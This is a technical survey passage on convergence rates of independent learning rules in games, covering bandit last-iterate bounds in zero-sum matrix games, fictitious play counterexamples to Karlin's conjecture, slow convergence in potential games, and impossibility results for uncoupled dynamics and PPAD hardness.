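If one player has only a single action, the game becomes a multi-armed bandit, in which a learner chooses among K "arms" with fixed but unknown average payoffs. In *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied how good the arm played in round t is guaranteed to be, for every t at once. Elimination algorithms keep playing every arm that could still be the best and drop an arm for good once the data rule it out. With high probability, every arm still in play after t rounds has an average payoff within order √(K log t/t) of the best, and no algorithm can guarantee a better power of t.

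Not every good bandit algorithm has this property. Optimistic algorithms, which favour arms they have rarely tried, have near-optimal regret but sometimes return to a bad arm in a late round. Requiring every late action to be good therefore restricts a single learner's choice of algorithm but does not slow the learner down.

### Two games that look the same

With two learners it does, as Fiegel and colleagues proved with a family of games in which each player has two actions. Each entry below is the probability that the row player loses 1 to the column player, and ε is a small number that may be positive or negative.

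| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| Row 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The column player's equilibrium strategy is (1/2, 1/2) whatever ε is. The row player's equilibrium strategy chooses row 1 with probability 1/(2 − 6ε), which is 0.515 if ε = 0.01 and 0.485 if ε = −0.01. The row player therefore has to find out the sign of ε. If its probability of choosing row 1 ends up on the wrong side of 1/2, the column player can gain at least |ε|/2 by switching to the better column.

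Suppose the column player chooses column 1 with probability 1/2 + δ. Then the row player loses with probability

1/2 + δ/3 − 2δε in row 1, and 1/2 − δ/3 in row 2.

If δ = 0, both rows lose exactly half the time in either game, so the row player can't learn which game it is in, however long it plays. If δ is small, the sign of ε changes the loss in row 1 by only 4δ|ε|. For ε = ±0.01, that difference is 0.02 when the column player always chooses column 1 (δ = 0.5), but 0.002 when δ = 0.05. The number of plays needed to detect a difference is inversely proportional to its square, so the row player needs 100 times as many plays when δ = 0.05.

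The rate follows from a short calculation. Suppose that the gap in round t is at most of order t^(−a).

1. The row player could gain |δ|/3 by switching to its better row when ε is negligible, so |δ| in round t can be at most of order t^(−a).
2. A round provides evidence about the sign of ε of order (δε)². Over T rounds this adds up to order ε²T^(1−2a).
3. The row player can identify the sign only if the total is at least of order 1. If |ε| is smaller than about T^(−(1/2−a)), it has to guess, and a wrong guess leaves a gap of at least |ε|/2.
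4. In one of the two games, the gap in round T is therefore at least of order T^(−(1/2−a)). This is compatible with the assumed rate only if a ≤ 1/2 − a, so a is at most 1/4.

A bandit learner tests an arm by playing it and can stop once the arm looks bad. Here the row player can learn about its own game only while the column player plays badly, which happens less and less as the players' strategies converge.

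The theorem's one debatable assumption is that nobody, including the column player, uses the column player's realised moves. Fiegel and colleagues assume this to rule out communication, and consider it reasonable because the column player's equilibrium strategy does not depend on ε. But a column player who remembered its own moves could in principle work out the sign of ε and pass it on through odd choices of strategy. The theorem does not cover such schemes, though it does allow the players to share random numbers in advance.

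### Expected gaps and squared gaps

The exponent depends on how one averages over the randomness in play. Fiegel and colleagues use the quantity (E[gapᵖ])^(1/p), which is the expected gap for p = 1 and the root-mean-square gap for p = 2. Because |δ| is at most 1/2, δ² is at most |δ|ᵖ for any p up to 2. In step 2, the expected evidence over T rounds is then at most of order ε²T^(1−pa). The final condition becomes a ≤ (1 − pa)/2, or

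a ≤ 1/(2 + p).

The best possible rate is therefore T^(−1/3) in expectation and T^(−1/4) in mean square.

A small expected gap still allows rare but large deviations. If the column player deviates by δ = 0.01 in every round, the evidence per round is proportional to 0.0001. If it instead makes constant-size deviations in 1% of rounds, the expected gap is of the same order, but the average evidence per round is proportional to 0.01, a hundred times as much. Averaging the squared gap removes this advantage because it gives rare large gaps more weight. A root-mean-square gap near 0.01 allows large deviations in only about 0.01% of rounds, so the average evidence is again proportional to 0.0001.

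### Explore or exploit

One of the algorithms in the same paper uses this directly. In each round, both players either explore, by playing one round of EXP3-IX, or exploit, by playing the average strategies that EXP3-IX has produced so far. For the expected gap, they explore in round t with probability t^(−1/3). Over a million rounds, they explore about 15,000 times. The average strategies then have a gap of order 1/√15,000, or about 0.008, and the probability of exploring has fallen to 0.01. Up to constants and logarithms, this matches the lower bound on the expected gap. Exploring with probability t^(−1/2) likewise matches the mean-square version of the bound.

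The two players must explore in the same rounds, because a player who explores against a near-equilibrium opponent learns almost nothing. Before the game starts, they draw one random number u between 0 and 1. Each player then adds up the exploration probabilities, starting from u, and explores whenever the total reaches a new whole number. This determines all the exploration rounds without further communication, but the players still need shared randomness.

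The strategies do not converge in the ordinary sense either. The players explore infinitely often, and their strategies in those rounds may be far from equilibrium, though the chance that a given round is an exploration round goes to zero. The constants in the bound are also large. With two actions per player, the bound on the root-mean-square gap drops below 1, the largest possible gap, only after about 100 trillion rounds.

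### From t^(−1/8) to t^(−1/4)

Cai, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, proved the first finite rate, without shared randomness. Their algorithm is a version of EXP3-IX with an entropy penalty that pulls strategies towards uniform play. The penalised game has a single equilibrium, whose gap in the original game is of the same order as the penalty. The penalty has to shrink over time, so this equilibrium moves, and the players have to follow it using noisy estimates. The rate is t^(−1/8) with high probability and t^(−1/6) in expectation.

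In *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Monotone Games under Bandit Feedback*, Dong, Wang and Yu (2024) extended the approach to monotone games and reported a rate of T^(−1/4). That rate is for a divergence from the equilibrium, which behaves like a squared distance, and Fiegel and colleagues point out that in general it implies only T^(−1/8) for the gap.

In 2025 Cai and colleagues showed that the gap falls to order t^(−1/5) after t rounds, with high probability. They used their reduction A2L, in which players play the running average of an internal learner's strategies. With bandit feedback, the players first have to estimate the payoff vector. In epoch k, they repeat the same strategies for about dk⁴ rounds, with a share 1/k of uniform play mixed in, so each of the d actions gets about k³ samples. The estimates have errors of order k^(−3/2), which the reduction multiplies by k, giving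 k^(−1/2). Cai and colleagues show that these errors add to the regret only through their squares, 1/k, whose sum grows logarithmically. After k epochs, or about k⁵ rounds, the gap is of order 1/k.

Fiegel and colleagues also proposed a regularised EXP3, which needs neither averages nor a shared draw and keeps the strength τ of its penalty fixed. After t rounds, the players' distance from the penalised equilibrium is of order 1/(τ√t), and that equilibrium has a gap of order τ. Setting τ to about T^(−1/4) balances the two errors at round T. With two actions each, the root-mean-square gap in round T is at most about 7.1 T^(−1/4), which is 0.1 after 25 million rounds.

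However, the players must know T in advance, and the guarantee is much weaker before round T. If T is 100 million, the bound is not useful for the first 10,000 rounds, and after a million rounds it is of order 0.1, while t^(−1/4) would be 0.03. Shrinking τ over time would be the natural remedy, but Fiegel and colleagues could not prove that it works. Restarting with a doubled horizon works if the players phase in each new run gradually, but they again need a shared random number to synchronize this.

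*Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, April 2026) removed both restrictions. Its penalty is minus the sum of the logarithms of the action probabilities, which grows without limit as any probability approaches zero. The step size is of order t^(−3/4) and the penalty's strength is of order t^(−1/4), up to a logarithm. With high probability, the gap is of order t^(−1/4) log t in every round.

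The log-barrier suits bandit feedback because it limits the effect of the large loss estimates that rare actions produce. Suppose a player loses 1 with an action of probability 0.001, so the estimated loss is 1,000. The proofs have to bound the square of this estimate, multiplied by a weight that depends on the penalty. With entropy the weight is the probability, which gives 0.001 × 1,000² = 1,000, while with the log-barrier it is the probability squared, which gives 1. The weighted square is small on average under entropy, because rare actions are rarely played, but under the log-barrier it is small in every round, as a high-probability guarantee requires.

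The proof also now tracks the size of the penalised gradient instead of a moving equilibrium. This size is near zero only when the players are close to equilibrium. Each round shrinks the squared size by a fraction of order 1/t, while noise adds an amount of order t^(−3/2). These effects balance when the squared size is of order t^(−1/2), so the size is of order t^(−1/4).

| Date | Method | Gap after t rounds | Type of guarantee |
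|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | EXP3-IX with entropy penalty | t^(−1/8) | High probability |
| 2023 | The same, with different settings | t^(−1/6) | In expectation |
| 2025 | A2L with estimated payoffs | t^(−1/5) | High probability |
| 2025 | Explore or exploit, shared draw | t^(−1/3) | In expectation |
| 2025 | Explore or exploit, shared draw | t^(−1/4) | Mean square |
| 2025 | Regularised EXP3 | t^(−1/4) | Mean square, only near a known horizon |
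| 2026 | Log-barrier | t^(−1/4) | High probability |

The table omits logarithms and the number of actions, d, but d affects which bound is better. Fiegel and colleagues did not work out how their 2026 log-barrier bound depends on d. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) extracted a factor of d² from their proof. With that factor, reaching a gap of ε takes about d⁸/ε⁴ rounds, against d/ε⁵ for A2L. The log-barrier bound is therefore better only if ε is below d^(−7), which is one in ten million for 10 actions. This compares guarantees, and the methods themselves may rank differently. The log-barrier method also extends to games with sequential moves at the same rate, and *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) adapted it to games with a changing state.

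### Seeing the opponent's moves

The lower bound no longer holds if the row player can see which column its opponent chose. At equilibrium the column player plays each column half the time, so the row player can compare its losses in each cell and estimate ε directly. The evidence per round is of order ε² instead of (δε)², which allows a rate of t^(−1/2). Companies that can see each other's prices are in this position, as are defenders who can see which target an attacker probed.

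In larger games, an equilibrium may rarely use some of the actions that the players need to learn about. If each player explores uniformly in a share q of rounds, a pair of actions that neither favours comes up with probability about q². After t rounds, the error in that pair's estimated payoff is about 1/(q√t). This equals the payoff lost to exploring, q, when q is t^(−1/4), so seeing the opponent's moves has not improved the rate.

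*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows with a small example that elimination also fails. The entries are the row player's losses, and ε is small, positive and unknown.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 | −ε |
| Row 3 | 0 | ε | 0 |

Row 1 with column 1 is an equilibrium. Row 3 with column 3 has a gap of 2ε, but the players can learn this only by playing row 2 with column 3 or row 3 with column 2. Both pairs have a gap of 1 + ε, so an elimination algorithm would discard them early.

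Hait and colleagues still reach t^(−1/2) by using a log-barrier penalty. The players work in epochs of doubling length. At the start of each epoch, they estimate the payoff matrix from the previous one, solve the estimated game with the penalty, and play that solution until the epoch ends. The more rarely a player uses an action in this solution, the less it could gain by switching to it, according to the estimates. This offsets the larger estimation error for rarely used actions. On two security games, with 61 × 21 and 39 × 35 actions and 10 million rounds, the method had a smaller gap than five alternatives, four of which ignored the opponent's moves.

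The gap in that result is of order d²/√t. In September 2026 Zhang lowered it to √(d/t), up to logarithms, which matches the lower bound for a single bandit learner with d arms. Observing the opponent's moves thus removes the whole slowdown from requiring last-iterate convergence, at least in the exponents. The constants are large, though. The algorithm works in phases that each halve the guaranteed gap. With 10 actions per player and 90% confidence, the first phase takes more than 40 million rounds to lower the guarantee from 2, the largest gap possible with payoffs between −1 and 1, to 1.

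In both methods, each player uses data that both can see to compute the opponent's strategy as well as its own. The players need no messages or shared random numbers, but each relies on the other to run the same algorithm.

### Strategies from a convex set

Prices, quantities and routes often vary continuously, so a player may choose a point in a convex set instead of a probability distribution over a few actions. In *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems*, Maiti, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied such games with payoffs xᵀAy, where each player sees only its own payoff, and obtained a rate of k^(−1/4) after k rounds, with high probability. Dong and colleagues had a rate of T^(−1/6) for this setting, but only for the expected strategies, which is a weak guarantee. If both players of matching pennies toss a coin once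 and then show the same side forever, their expected strategies are at equilibrium, but the strategies they play have the largest possible gap.

Maiti and colleagues also use the A2L reduction, with phases of about t³ rounds. In half the rounds of phase t, on average, a player plays its running average. In the others, it moves a fraction 1/t² of the way from that average towards a test point. In phase 10 the fraction is 1%. If the running average earns 0.400 and the shifted point earns 0.403, the test point would earn (0.403 − 0.99 × 0.400)/0.01 = 0.7. The player can thus measure the payoff of a possibly bad strategy without ever playing it.

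The players here see the exact payoff of the two points they chose, not the outcome of randomly drawn actions. The only noise comes from the opponent's small shifts. These are also on the scale of 0.01, so dividing by 0.01 does not magnify the noise a hundredfold, as it would with ordinary noise. The feedback is therefore much more informative than in matrix games with sampled actions, and Maiti and colleagues warn against comparing the two rates directly. The lower bound of Fiegel and colleagues relies on random payoffs, so it does not prove that k^(−1/4) is the best possible rate in this setting.

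## How slow can fictitious play be?

George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1949. Unlike most of the rules so far, it has no step size or penalty to limit how strongly a player reacts to past payoffs. In every round, each player plays a best response to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions. This is the action that would have earned the most in total against those past actions, so fictitious play is Hedge with an infinitely large step size. It is an independent rule that needs full-information feedback.

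Fictitious play is not a no-regret rule. Suppose two actions have payoffs (0.5, 0) in the first round and then alternate between (0, 1) and (1, 0). From round 2 on, fictitious play always picks the action with the larger total, which earns nothing that round. Either fixed action would earn about 1/2 a round, so the player's regret grows linearly. The argument that gives Hedge its rate in zero-sum games therefore does not apply, and any rate has to be derived from the way two such players interact.

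### Nine rounds of rock-paper-scissors

A win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. Both players start with rock and break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors, so they always make the same move. The totals below are what each action would have scored against the opponent's moves so far.

| Round | Both play | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | Paper | −1 | 1 | 0 |
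| 3 | Paper | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Paper | −3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | Scissors | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | Scissors | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| 7 | Scissors | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 8 | Scissors | 1 | −3 | 2 |
| 9 | Scissors | 2 | −4 | 2 |

The players then play rock for seven rounds, paper for nine and scissors for eleven. The current action always ties with itself, so its total payoff stays the same while the action that beats it gains 1 a round. In each run, the action that beats the current one starts further behind than in the last, so the run lasts two rounds longer.

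After t rounds there have been about √t runs, and the largest total is about (2/3)√t. The duality gap of the players' frequencies is twice the largest total divided by t, or about 1.33/√t. After 900 rounds each player has chosen rock 280 times, paper 300 times and scissors 320 times, and the gap is 0.044. Only the frequencies converge, since in every round both players choose the same action and each could gain 1 by switching.

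### Robinson's theorem and Karlin's conjecture

Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that the players' action frequencies approach the set of Nash equilibria in every zero-sum game, for any starting moves and tie-breaking rule. Her proof removes one row or column of the payoff matrix at a time. Working through these steps gives a convergence rate of t^(−1/(m+n−2)) for a game with m rows and n columns. With ten actions per player, the rate is t^(−1/18), so halving the guaranteed gap takes about 260,000 times as many rounds.

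Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate is t^(−1/2) in all zero-sum games, and the conjecture stood for 55 years. Simulations and the analogy with no-regret rules supported it, and a continuous-time version of fictitious play converges even faster, at a rate of 1/t.

*A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) refutes the conjecture for the case in which ties may be broken arbitrarily at each step. In the counterexample, the row player wins 1 if both players choose the same one of n actions, and otherwise both players get 0. Some ways of breaking ties make the gap shrink only like t^(−1/n).

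The construction nests slow games inside each other. With three actions, play moves in loops, and for part of each loop both players use only two actions, as in a slow run of the two-action game. Let G be the gap multiplied by t. Each loop lasts a number of rounds proportional to G and increases G by about √G. G therefore grows like t^(2/3), and the gap shrinks like t^(−1/3). Each further action adds another level of nesting.

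This slowdown requires someone to repeatedly pick the most damaging tied action. *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono, 2019) shows that if each player instead breaks ties in a fixed order, the rate in the same game is t^(−1/2). The t^(−1/2) upper bound holds for every diagonal payoff matrix with positive entries. The argument is similar to the one for rock-paper-scissors. G rises by at most a constant in each cycle of play, and a cycle lasts at least G rounds.

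*Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) extends the t^(−1/2) rate to a second class of games. In these games, any number of actions form a circle, and each action beats one neighbour and loses to the other, with arbitrary positive stakes. The rate holds with any tie-breaking rule, provided both players use the same one and start identically. It still seemed possible that Karlin was right about every game with sensible tie-breaking.

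### Slow games without ties

*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, July 2025) shows that fictitious play can converge slowly under any tie-breaking rule. In its example, each player has ten actions. Nine form three copies of rock-paper-scissors, and the players use the tenth only once, as an opening move. No ties occur after the first round, so the tie-breaking rule has no effect, and the gap shrinks like t^(−1/3).

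Play stays in one copy for a while, then moves to the next. The payoffs between copies undo much of the progress in the copies not being played, so when play returns to a copy, it resumes almost as if it had just started. After k stays, about 36k³ rounds have passed and the largest total is about 2k². The gap falls to 0.001 after roughly 50 million rounds, compared with 1.8 million in ordinary rock-paper-scissors. Apart from the opening move, payoffs in both games lie between −1 and 1.

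In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) then showed that convergence can be slower than t^(−1/3). For every integer k ≥ 2, they built a game with (k+1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap is of order t^(−1/k). Both players begin with a prescribed action, and after that every best response is unique.

| k | Actions per player | Gap | Extra rounds to halve the gap |
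|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | t^(−1/2) | 4 times as many |
| 3 | 11 | t^(−1/3) | 8 times as many |
| 4 | 20 | t^(−1/4) | 16 times as many |
| 5 | 31 | t^(−1/5) | 32 times as many |
| 8 | 76 | t^(−1/8) | 256 times as many |

The recursion relies on the largest total in rock-paper-scissors growing fastest early in play. Play divides into phases of three runs, one for each action. Phase q lasts about 9q rounds and raises the largest total by 1, so later phases raise it more slowly. Convergence is slow when the largest total grows fast, so keeping it slow requires repeatedly returning the players to early phases.

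In stage q of the larger game, the players go through phases q to 2q − 1. This takes on the order of q² rounds and raises the largest total by about q. Extra actions then restore the differences between the three totals to their values at the start of phase q + 1, but keep the totals at their higher level. The next stage can therefore start from phase q + 1 instead of phase 2q. After Q stages, the largest total is of order Q² and the number of rounds t is of order Q³, so the gap is of order 1/Q, or t^(−1/3). Applying the same step to the new game gives t^(−1/4), and so on.

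The payoffs never change, so best responses alone have to produce this schedule. One extra action marks the end of a stage. Its total overtakes the leader's only after the last phase is complete. Playing it once triggers a group of reset actions that lower the totals of all the older actions, then a group that raises them to the required pattern. Going from rate t^(−1/k) to t^(−1/(k+1)) takes k + 1 new actions in each group plus the marker, or 2k + 3 in all. Summing over these steps and adding the three original actions and the opening move gives (k+1)² − 5 actions. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono developed the construction with the help of ChatGPT and Gemini, and checked it in the proof language Lean.

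No positive exponent therefore works for all zero-sum games, even if the constant can depend on the game. Robinson's bound still holds for each fixed game size, but with 20 actions per player it guarantees only t^(−1/38), while the slow game of that size converges at t^(−1/4). Nobody knows which rate is closer to the worst case without ties. The slow games are also carefully constructed. On random payoff matrices, fictitious play still appears to converge at t^(−1/2), and Karlin's conjecture remains open for such matrices.

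### Convergence to a set, not a point

Robinson's theorem says that the frequencies approach the set of equilibria. If the set contains more than one point, they may keep wandering around in it. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, proved that in some games they must, under any tie-breaking rule. The title is broader than the theorem, which shows that a player's frequencies cannot settle if

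- neither player has a strictly dominated action,
- the player's equilibrium strategies fill a region of positive volume among all its mixed strategies,
- every one of those strategies gives every action a positive probability, and
- the player's initial frequencies lie outside that region, as they do if it starts with no history.

In Moon's simplest example, the entries are the row player's payoffs.

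| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

In equilibrium the column player always chooses column 3, and the row player may choose row 1 with any probability between 1/4 and 3/4. While the row player's frequency of row 1 is inside that range, the column player chooses column 3, which has the same payoff in both rows. The ranking of the rows therefore doesn't change, and the row player repeats one row until its frequency leaves the range. The column player then chooses another column, which eventually reverses the ranking and moves the frequency back across the range. Moving from 1/4 to 3/4 takes twice as many rounds as all the play before it, so the swings take longer each time and never shrink.

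The duality gap still goes to zero here. A zero-sum game with payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution has only one equilibrium, so fictitious play converges to it. The problem arises in games with structured payoffs, such as small whole numbers.

### Choosing the step greedily

Fictitious play moves the players' frequencies a fraction 1/(t+1) of the way towards their latest best responses. Markakis and Santorinaios (2026), in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, instead choose the fraction that minimizes the duality gap, subject to a small minimum δ. Without the minimum, play can get stuck. In rock-paper-scissors, the first gap-minimizing step leads from rock to a mixture of 1/3 rock and 2/3 paper, against which paper and scissors are equally good. If the tie goes to paper, the next gap-minimizing step is zero.

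In random games with n = 50 and n = 500 actions per player, the gap fell roughly like n/T until it levelled off at a value that depends on δ. With 50 actions, the method reached a gap of 0.0001 in about 4 seconds, compared with 195 seconds for ordinary fictitious play.

The evidence for a 1/T rate is experimental, because the proof is flawed. Markakis and Santorinaios state a rate of 1/(κT), where κ is the largest possible ratio of the best response's lead over the next-best response to the duality gap. But their proof requires the ratio never to fall below κ. Defining κ as the smallest ratio would not help, because in games such as rock-paper-scissors two responses can be almost tied far from equilibrium, which makes the smallest ratio zero. The method is also no longer independent learning, since computing the step requires both players' strategies and the payoff matrix.

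### Shared interests and the spiral

Fictitious play can cycle forever outside zero-sum games, as Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 using a game with three actions per player. Every independent rule has difficulties in general games. Potential games seem much easier. In these games, when one player alone changes its strategy, a single function changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. The simplest case is a game in which both players always receive the same payoff. Dov Monderer and Shapley proved in 1996 that fictitious play converges in potential games, but they did not show how quickly.

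Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023) showed in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* that fictitious play can take extremely long to converge. This is their example with six actions, in which both players receive the amount shown.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
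| 4 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The players start at the 1 in the bottom left corner. From each positive payoff below 11, only one change of action by a single player leads to a higher payoff, and these changes trace a spiral to the 11. Players who took turns choosing the best reply to the other's current action would reach it in ten moves.

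Fictitious players compare totals instead. Suppose they are at the 5, in row 5 and column 2. Row 2 would now earn 6 per round, 1 more than row 5. But row 5 has a total of 76 from earlier rounds and row 2 has a total of 0, so row 2 needs 76 rounds to catch up. By then column 2 has a total of 455, and column 5 needs 455 rounds to catch up.

| Current payoff | Rounds spent there |
|---|---|
| 5 | 76 |
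| 6 | 455 |
| 7 | 3,186 |
| 8 | 25,487 |
| 9 | 229,384 |
| 10 | 2,293,839 |

The players stay at payoff k about k times as long as at payoff k − 1. Even if ties always go to the newer action, they first reach the 11 after about 2.6 million rounds. With ten actions each, the same calculation gives about 4 × 10¹⁵ rounds. The delay affects accuracy more than earnings, because the players spend most of this time at a payoff of 10 out of 11. As the game grows, each step of the spiral becomes a smaller share of the largest payoff, so the bound applies only if the equilibrium must be more precise in larger games.

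Fictitious play can be even slower with more than two players. *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) constructs a game in which each of n players has two actions. A path of rising potential runs through the 2ⁿ joint actions without ever coming close to an earlier part of itself, and it can contain a fixed share C of all the joint actions. The players have to follow every step of this path, so fictitious play takes at least (C2ⁿ)! rounds.

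Learning rules that randomise can also be slow. Anagnostides and colleagues adapted the spiral to every follow-the-regularised-leader rule whose penalty treats all actions alike, including Hedge. With m actions per player and uniform starting strategies, these rules can take a number of rounds exponential in m log m to come within a polynomially small distance of equilibrium. This holds for constant step sizes and for step sizes that shrink like t^(−α) with α below 1.

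Yet with a small enough step size, the shared payoff never falls from one round to the next. Zero-sum games lack such a steadily improving quantity, but even with it the players have no useful convergence rate. Single-agent proofs also need each improvement to depend on the size of the gradient. Here it depends only on how far the players move, and a player with a long history may hardly move even when another action is much better.

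Suppose one action has a payoff of 1 and another 0 for 1,000 rounds, and then the payoffs swap. Hedge needs another 1,000 rounds to give the two actions equal probability. Projected gradient ascent with a step size of 0.1 switches completely in 20 rounds because it doesn't accumulate the old lead. In potential games, it comes within ε of equilibrium in O(1/ε²) rounds. Not accumulating old leads also helps policy gradient in games with a changing state.

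## Can any independent learning rule find Nash equilibria in every game?

Every rule described so far fails to reach a Nash equilibrium in some games, or takes extremely long to reach one. Researchers have also proved limits that apply to whole classes of rules, so a better rule in the same class would face them too. Some of these limits concern the paths that strategies can follow, some the computation needed to find an equilibrium, and some the information that players have to exchange.

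### Three players who want to mismatch

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, introduced the term "uncoupled" for learning in which each player's strategy adjusts without using the other players' payoff functions. In their continuous-time model, the velocity of a player's strategy may depend only on everyone's current strategies and that player's own payoff function. They considered only games with a single Nash equilibrium, which should be the easiest case. A rule that could use everyone's payoffs could move the players straight towards that equilibrium.

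Their counterexample modifies a game that James Jordan published in 1993. Three players sit in a circle, each with two actions, and each wants to choose a different action from the next player. Player i earns aᵢ if it plays its first action and the next player plays its second, 1 if it plays its second and the next player plays its first, and 0 if the two actions match. In Jordan's game every aᵢ is 1, and in the only equilibrium every player chooses each action with probability 1/2.

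When the aᵢ differ slightly from 1, player 3 is willing to randomise only if player 1 plays its first action with probability a₃/(1 + a₃). Player 1's equilibrium strategy therefore depends on a number that appears only in player 3's payoffs, and the proof builds on this dependence. If a₃ is 1.1, for example, player 1 has to play its first action with probability 0.524 instead of 0.5, although its own payoffs are unchanged.

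1. With a₃ = 1.1 and the other two numbers equal to 1, the equilibrium is (0.524, 0.5, 0.5). A rule that converges to it must come to rest there, so player 1's velocity at that point is zero.
2. An uncoupled rule gives player 1 the same velocity in Jordan's game, because player 1's payoffs are the same. Player 1 also stands still at (0.524, 0.5, 0.5) when the equilibrium is at 0.5.
3. The same holds for every a₃ close to 1. As long as the other two players are at 0.5, nothing pushes player 1 back from a small deviation. By symmetry, this is true of all three players.
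4. The Jacobian is the matrix that records how each player's velocity responds to a small change in each player's strategy. Its diagonal contains the players' responses to their own deviations, which are all zero, so its trace, the sum of the diagonal, is zero too.

The trace equals the sum of the eigenvalues, whose real parts are the rates at which small deviations grow or shrink. Stability requires all of these real parts to be negative, so a zero trace rules it out.

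If the players follow their gradients, each one's strategy changes at a rate of −2 times the next player's deviation from 0.5. The eigenvalues of this system are −2 and 1 ± 1.73i, so the players return to equilibrium only if all three deviate by the same amount. Any other deviation has a component that grows about 2.7-fold per unit of time as the players circle the equilibrium.

Hart and Mas-Colell did not assume that players try to improve their payoffs, so the obstacle is purely a lack of information. But their theorem covers only smooth, deterministic rules whose velocity depends on the current strategies alone, so it does not apply to players who remember the past or experiment at random.

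### A loop of equilibria

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) drops the requirement that rules be uncoupled. Players may know all payoffs and coordinate, provided that their strategies change continuously and deterministically and depend only on the current ones. The paper gives a game in which every such rule still fails. Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens introduced this game in 1986. The row player's payoff is listed first.

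| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row 2 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Row 3 | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six of the nine cells are equilibria, and they form a closed loop. Written as (row, column), the loop goes through (1,1), (1,3), (2,3), (2,2), (3,2), and (3,1), then back to (1,1). At each step one player switches between two actions that earn it the same payoff, so every mixture of the two is also an equilibrium. The game has no other equilibria.

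The loop has a hole in the middle, but the set of all strategy pairs has none. A continuous process cannot draw the whole set onto the loop, because that would open a hole, just as pressing a solid disc onto its rim would tear it. Milionis and colleagues made this precise with the Conley index, an algebraic measure of shape from dynamical systems theory.

The paper requires convergence to survive arbitrarily small errors. For games without such degenerate ties, which are almost all games, it describes a rule that meets this standard. The rule fixes one equilibrium y in advance and moves the players straight towards it, at a speed proportional to what they could still gain by deviating. In the loop game, this rule also takes every starting point to some equilibrium. But a tiny error can push the players off the loop, the rule then carries them to y, and further tiny errors can move them along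 the loop back to where they were. Under the theorem's definition, this counts as a failure to converge. The abstract's claim that some starting points never end up at an equilibrium is therefore broader than the theorem.

Milionis and colleagues extended the result to approximate equilibria, with errors up to about 0.09 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1, and to a set of games with positive volume. This version applies only to rules whose possible resting places are all the approximate equilibria and nothing else. It doesn't cover a rule that moves straight to one exact equilibrium, which still works in a slightly perturbed version of the loop game.

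The topological limit is therefore narrow. In most games the real difficulty with the straight-line rule is that somebody has to find y first.

### Following a line to its end

A huge set of points is joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out of it, so the arrows form separate lines and loops. Given a point where one line begins, the task is to find any other point where a line begins or ends. Such a point must exist, because the line has to end somewhere. But there may be 2¹⁰⁰ points, described only by a short program that reports the neighbours of any given point, and following the line one step at a time could take longer than the age of the universe.

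PPAD is the class of search problems that can be translated into this one. A problem in the class is PPAD-complete if every other problem in the class can be translated into it. No known algorithm solves PPAD-complete problems in time bounded by a power of the input size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, together with Chen and Deng, showed in 2006 that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016), in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, summarise how the difficulty depends on accuracy. For two players with N actions each, finding an equilibrium to within 1/N is already PPAD-complete. At a fixed accuracy such as 0.01, the best known algorithm takes roughly N^(log N) steps, which grows faster than any power of N but much more slowly than an exponential.

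These results also limit learning, because a computer can simulate learners. Suppose a rule whose updates take polynomial time guaranteed an error of at most N²/√T after T rounds in every two-player game. The error would fall to 1/N after N⁶ rounds. A single computer with both payoff tables could play both sides for N⁶ rounds and output the result, solving a PPAD-complete problem in polynomial time. For such rules, the same argument excludes every guarantee of the form "a power of N divided by a power of T", whether it concerns the current or the average strategies, and even if the players know each other's payoffs.

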